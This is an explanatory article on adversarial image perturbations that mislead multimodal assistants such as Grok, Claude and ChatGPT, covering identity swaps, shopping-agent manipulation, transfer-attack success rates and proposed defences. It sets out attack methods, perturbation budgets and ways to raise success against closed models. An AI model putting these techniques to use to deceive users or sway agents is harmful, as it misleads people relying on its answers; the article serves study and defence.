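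For the product test, the researchers showed the models a $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock. Every model recommended the Casio. After the researchers moved the $50 watch's embedding towards that of a $10,000 Rolex, every model recommended the $50 watch. An attack can also be used against a competitor's product. All six models preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung watch until the researchers perturbed the Apple Watch towards a toy made of candy, with a budget of only 4/255. Most of the models then switched to the Samsung according to the main text, or all of them according to the figure caption.

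The researchers also gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in assistant, a screenshot of Amazon's results for "smart watch". They had replaced one product's image with a picture of a candy watch, perturbed towards an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended that product and described it as more premium than the others.

These are single comparisons, so they don't show how often a seller would succeed. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) describes a more systematic test for agents that operate a computer. The test places an altered product picture beside four randomly chosen products of the same kind, five times in each of the five positions, so that an agent's preference for one position isn't mistaken for an effect of the attack. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), another study of shopping agents, a merchant alters only its own product picture but is assumed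 to know the page layout. The paper therefore presents its results as a controlled benchmark rather than a claim about live shops.

### How an error travels onward

Reverse image search may not help an assistant check a suspicious picture, because the search engine can make the same mistake. When the researchers perturbed a photograph of Trump towards Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk. For a perturbed portrait of the serial killer Ted Bundy, Google, Yandex and Bing returned only generic results. A screenshot of a perturbed image also misled the search, so the attack can survive some ordinary copying.

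The error can also change what an image generator draws. The researchers gave Grok an unaltered photograph of Musk and the perturbed portrait of Bundy, and asked for a picture of the guiltier person's arrest. Grok no longer recognized Bundy, so it chose Musk, and the generator drew him.

When the assistants edited a single perturbed portrait, the planted identity mostly stayed out of the new picture. The model's decision followed the planted person, but the generator usually drew the original one. In a 15% sample that the researchers inspected, most of the pictures showed the original person exactly, and in the others some facial features had changed. The researchers suggest that the part of the system that judges the request relies on the embedding, which the perturbation has moved, while the generator works from the visible content, which has hardly changed. (The study also found that perturbed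 images could get past some content-moderation checks.)

This explanation fits the finding in *Not Just Text* that Stable Diffusion 3, which doesn't use CLIP's image encoder, barely reacted to planted words. But it is still a guess about closed systems, and the altered faces suggest that some of the planted concept reaches the generator.

In another of the study's examples, which seems to contradict this, the researchers optimized random noise towards the text "Elon Musk is smoking" and asked Grok for a new image based on the result. Grok drew a realistic picture of Musk smoking. However, a figure resembling Musk and pieces of the words were visible in the optimized noise, so Grok could have used those. There was also no original photograph to preserve.

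### Where the attacks fail

Readable text is the main obstacle to the attack. When the researchers perturbed only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model, so they had to perturb the whole screenshot, including the words. Even then, when a user asked what the article said about the person, the model gave the right name, because the question directed it to the text and it then looked up the full article.

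Open questions can expose the planted concept. In one example, the researchers made a package of the painkiller Tylenol resemble Roaccutane and asked Grok whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. Grok wrongly said no, but its long explanation mentioned Roaccutane, which a user holding a box of Tylenol would probably notice. When asked for a one-sentence answer, Grok repeated the false warning without mentioning Roaccutane. But an attacker on a social network often can't control how other people phrase their questions.

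The noise is also sometimes noticeable, especially in large pictures. Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all described an original portrait and its perturbed copy as two different people, but all three picked out the manipulated image when asked which one it was. A system could therefore have the model check for tampering before answering the user. But choosing between two versions is easier than judging a single picture, and the study doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly suspect an ordinary compressed photograph.

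Smaller perturbations are harder to see but less effective. In the identity test, a budget of 4/255 almost never produced the intended name, while 16/255 worked much better than 8/255. Smaller perturbations can be effective when the attacker has access to the model. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Western Ontario used a white-box attack to replace objects in photographs at 4/255. In videos, they achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of cases while changing each pixel value by at most 1/255. They designed those perturbations for one model and did not require them to survive compression.

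The ETH Zurich researchers also picked suitable source and target images by hand. They call their success rates strict lower bounds because a real attacker could test many variants in private and publish only one that works. That is reasonable if the attacker can use any picture, but less convincing if a particular photograph has to produce a particular claim, since hand-picked images probably succeed more often than randomly chosen ones.

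### Tests on later models and with stronger attacks

Later studies of whole-scene replacement show that attacks have improved alongside the models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that matches the target at several late layers of the surrogate encoders, not only at the final output. It succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack using the same surrogates. On GPT-5.4 the rates were 77.2% and 29.1%, and on Claude 4.6 they were 81.6% and 42.8%.

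In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues reported in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that their attack consistently did better than earlier transfer attacks on both open and commercial models. Their method matches groups of patches as well as the whole image, and varies brightness and colour balance during optimization.

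Claude had been the most resistant model in several earlier tests, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, found the same with older attacks. At 16/255, M-Attack fooled GPT-5 on 96 of 100 image pairs but Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 9. Their own method covers parts of the source image with grey squares, queries a vision-language model about the image's content, and concentrates the perturbation where covering the image changes the answer most. Success on Claude rose to 64% when they queried an open model and to 70% when they sent about 120 queries per image to Claude itself, so some of Claude's apparent robustness was due to the weakness of the older attacks.

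The scores again depend heavily on what counts as success. The table shows scores for the version that queried the target model itself, as the model's description had to match the target picture's description more and more closely.

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
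| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

At a smaller budget of 8/255, the paper reports success rates of 82% on GPT-5 and 46% on Gemini. At 4/255, the rates on the three models are 26%, 11% and 1%. All five figures are identical to the ones Li and colleagues published in 2025 for M-Attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. This may be a copying error, so the figures are poor evidence about the newer models.

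Rates from different studies are also hard to compare. M-Attack fooled Claude Sonnet 4.6 9% of the time in one of these studies and a model listed as Claude 4.6 43% of the time in the other. The studies used different surrogates and may have tested different versions of Claude. Comparing attacks within a study is safer than treating any single rate as a property of the model.

### Whether such attacks matter in practice

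For years, critics of this research doubted that real attackers had any use for it. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarial attacks that matter*, asked whether any real attacks existed yet. He checked whether examples had new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model, meaning a plausible account of who attacks and with what access. Most had new ideas but failed at least one of the other two tests. Florian Tramèr, one of the ETH Zurich researchers, gave a talk the same year on whether adversarial machine learning research mattered.

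One reason for doubt was that attackers seldom need an invisible change. Someone who wants a car to miss a road sign can cover the sign. Zhang and colleagues reply that attacks on assistants do harm because the change is hard to see. The user has to see an image of the real Moon landing while the model responds to something else, and an obvious alteration would give the attack away. Their study tests real systems, as Carlini demanded, and applies an old algorithm for a new purpose.

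The reply is stronger for news photographs than for shopping. A dishonest seller can already use a false description or a fake logo, and *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) combines altered pictures with reworded but truthful product descriptions. A perturbation does give the seller the advantage of being hard to prove afterwards. But attackers of deployed machine-learning systems have mostly used simple tactics, and may keep using them while they work.

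The argument also depends on people believing assistants, which the ETH Zurich study did not test. Other research supports this. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and the search assistant Perplexity to check facts on X between February and September 2025. In two experiments with 705 Americans, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that people changed their judgements of headlines after a chatbot's fact-check, even when the check was wrong or inconclusive. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites evidence that knowing a fact-check comes from AI doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. But this research concerns posts and headlines in general, not perturbed pictures, and *Fact-check?* also cites a finding that Grok's replies often reach only small audiences. One false reply may therefore do little harm unless someone spreads it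 further.

There seem to be no public reports of anyone using such an attack outside research. The ETH Zurich researchers themselves write about what platforms should do if the attacks start to appear. On 3 February 2026, they told xAI, the company behind Grok, about their findings and offered to wait two months before publishing, but received no response. No other company appears to have responded publicly to the study.

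### Remedies outside the model

The researchers don't expect a robust encoder soon, because adaptive attacks have so often broken earlier defences. They also point out that an attacker who can keep trying may get past a defence that stops 95% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Failures on the same photograph would probably be related, so the chance could be lower. The researchers therefore propose changes to the systems around the model.

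One possible safeguard is for models to state their reasoning, so that users can notice when it doesn't fit the picture. Longer reasoning may not correct the mistake itself. Nie and colleagues report that more reasoning effort did not reliably defend against their attack and could even strengthen it. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the open-model version of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded 60% of the time with extended thinking and 64% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

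Whether visible reasoning helps users notice a wrong answer depends on what they already know. It would help someone holding a box of Tylenol who reads an answer about Roaccutane. Someone who can't tell a death cap from an oyster mushroom wouldn't notice the error in an answer that mentions oyster mushrooms. An explanation that a historical photograph looks manipulated would also seem to fit the picture.

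Another proposed defense is to verify where an image came from. A camera can cryptographically sign a photograph, which will then fail the check if its pixels are later changed, unless the system allows that kind of edit. The check doesn't rely on detecting perturbations, so an attacker can't evade it by making them harder to detect. But it helps only when the image has a valid signature. The original photographs of Apollo 11 and the Kennedy assassination have none, and a seller could upload an unsigned product picture unless the shop required a signature. The researchers call this remedy hypothetical for now.

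They also suggest that platforms give model answers less authority by limiting how far the answers spread, labelling them as possibly manipulated, and sending corrections to people who saw a false one. Limits and labels would affect correct answers too. *Fact-check?* reports that, on 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, close to the 59.3% agreement among the fact-checkers. A general warning could therefore make people ignore useful checks along with manipulated ones. Corrections avoid this problem, but someone first has to discover that the answer was false, which may be hard to tell from the picture.
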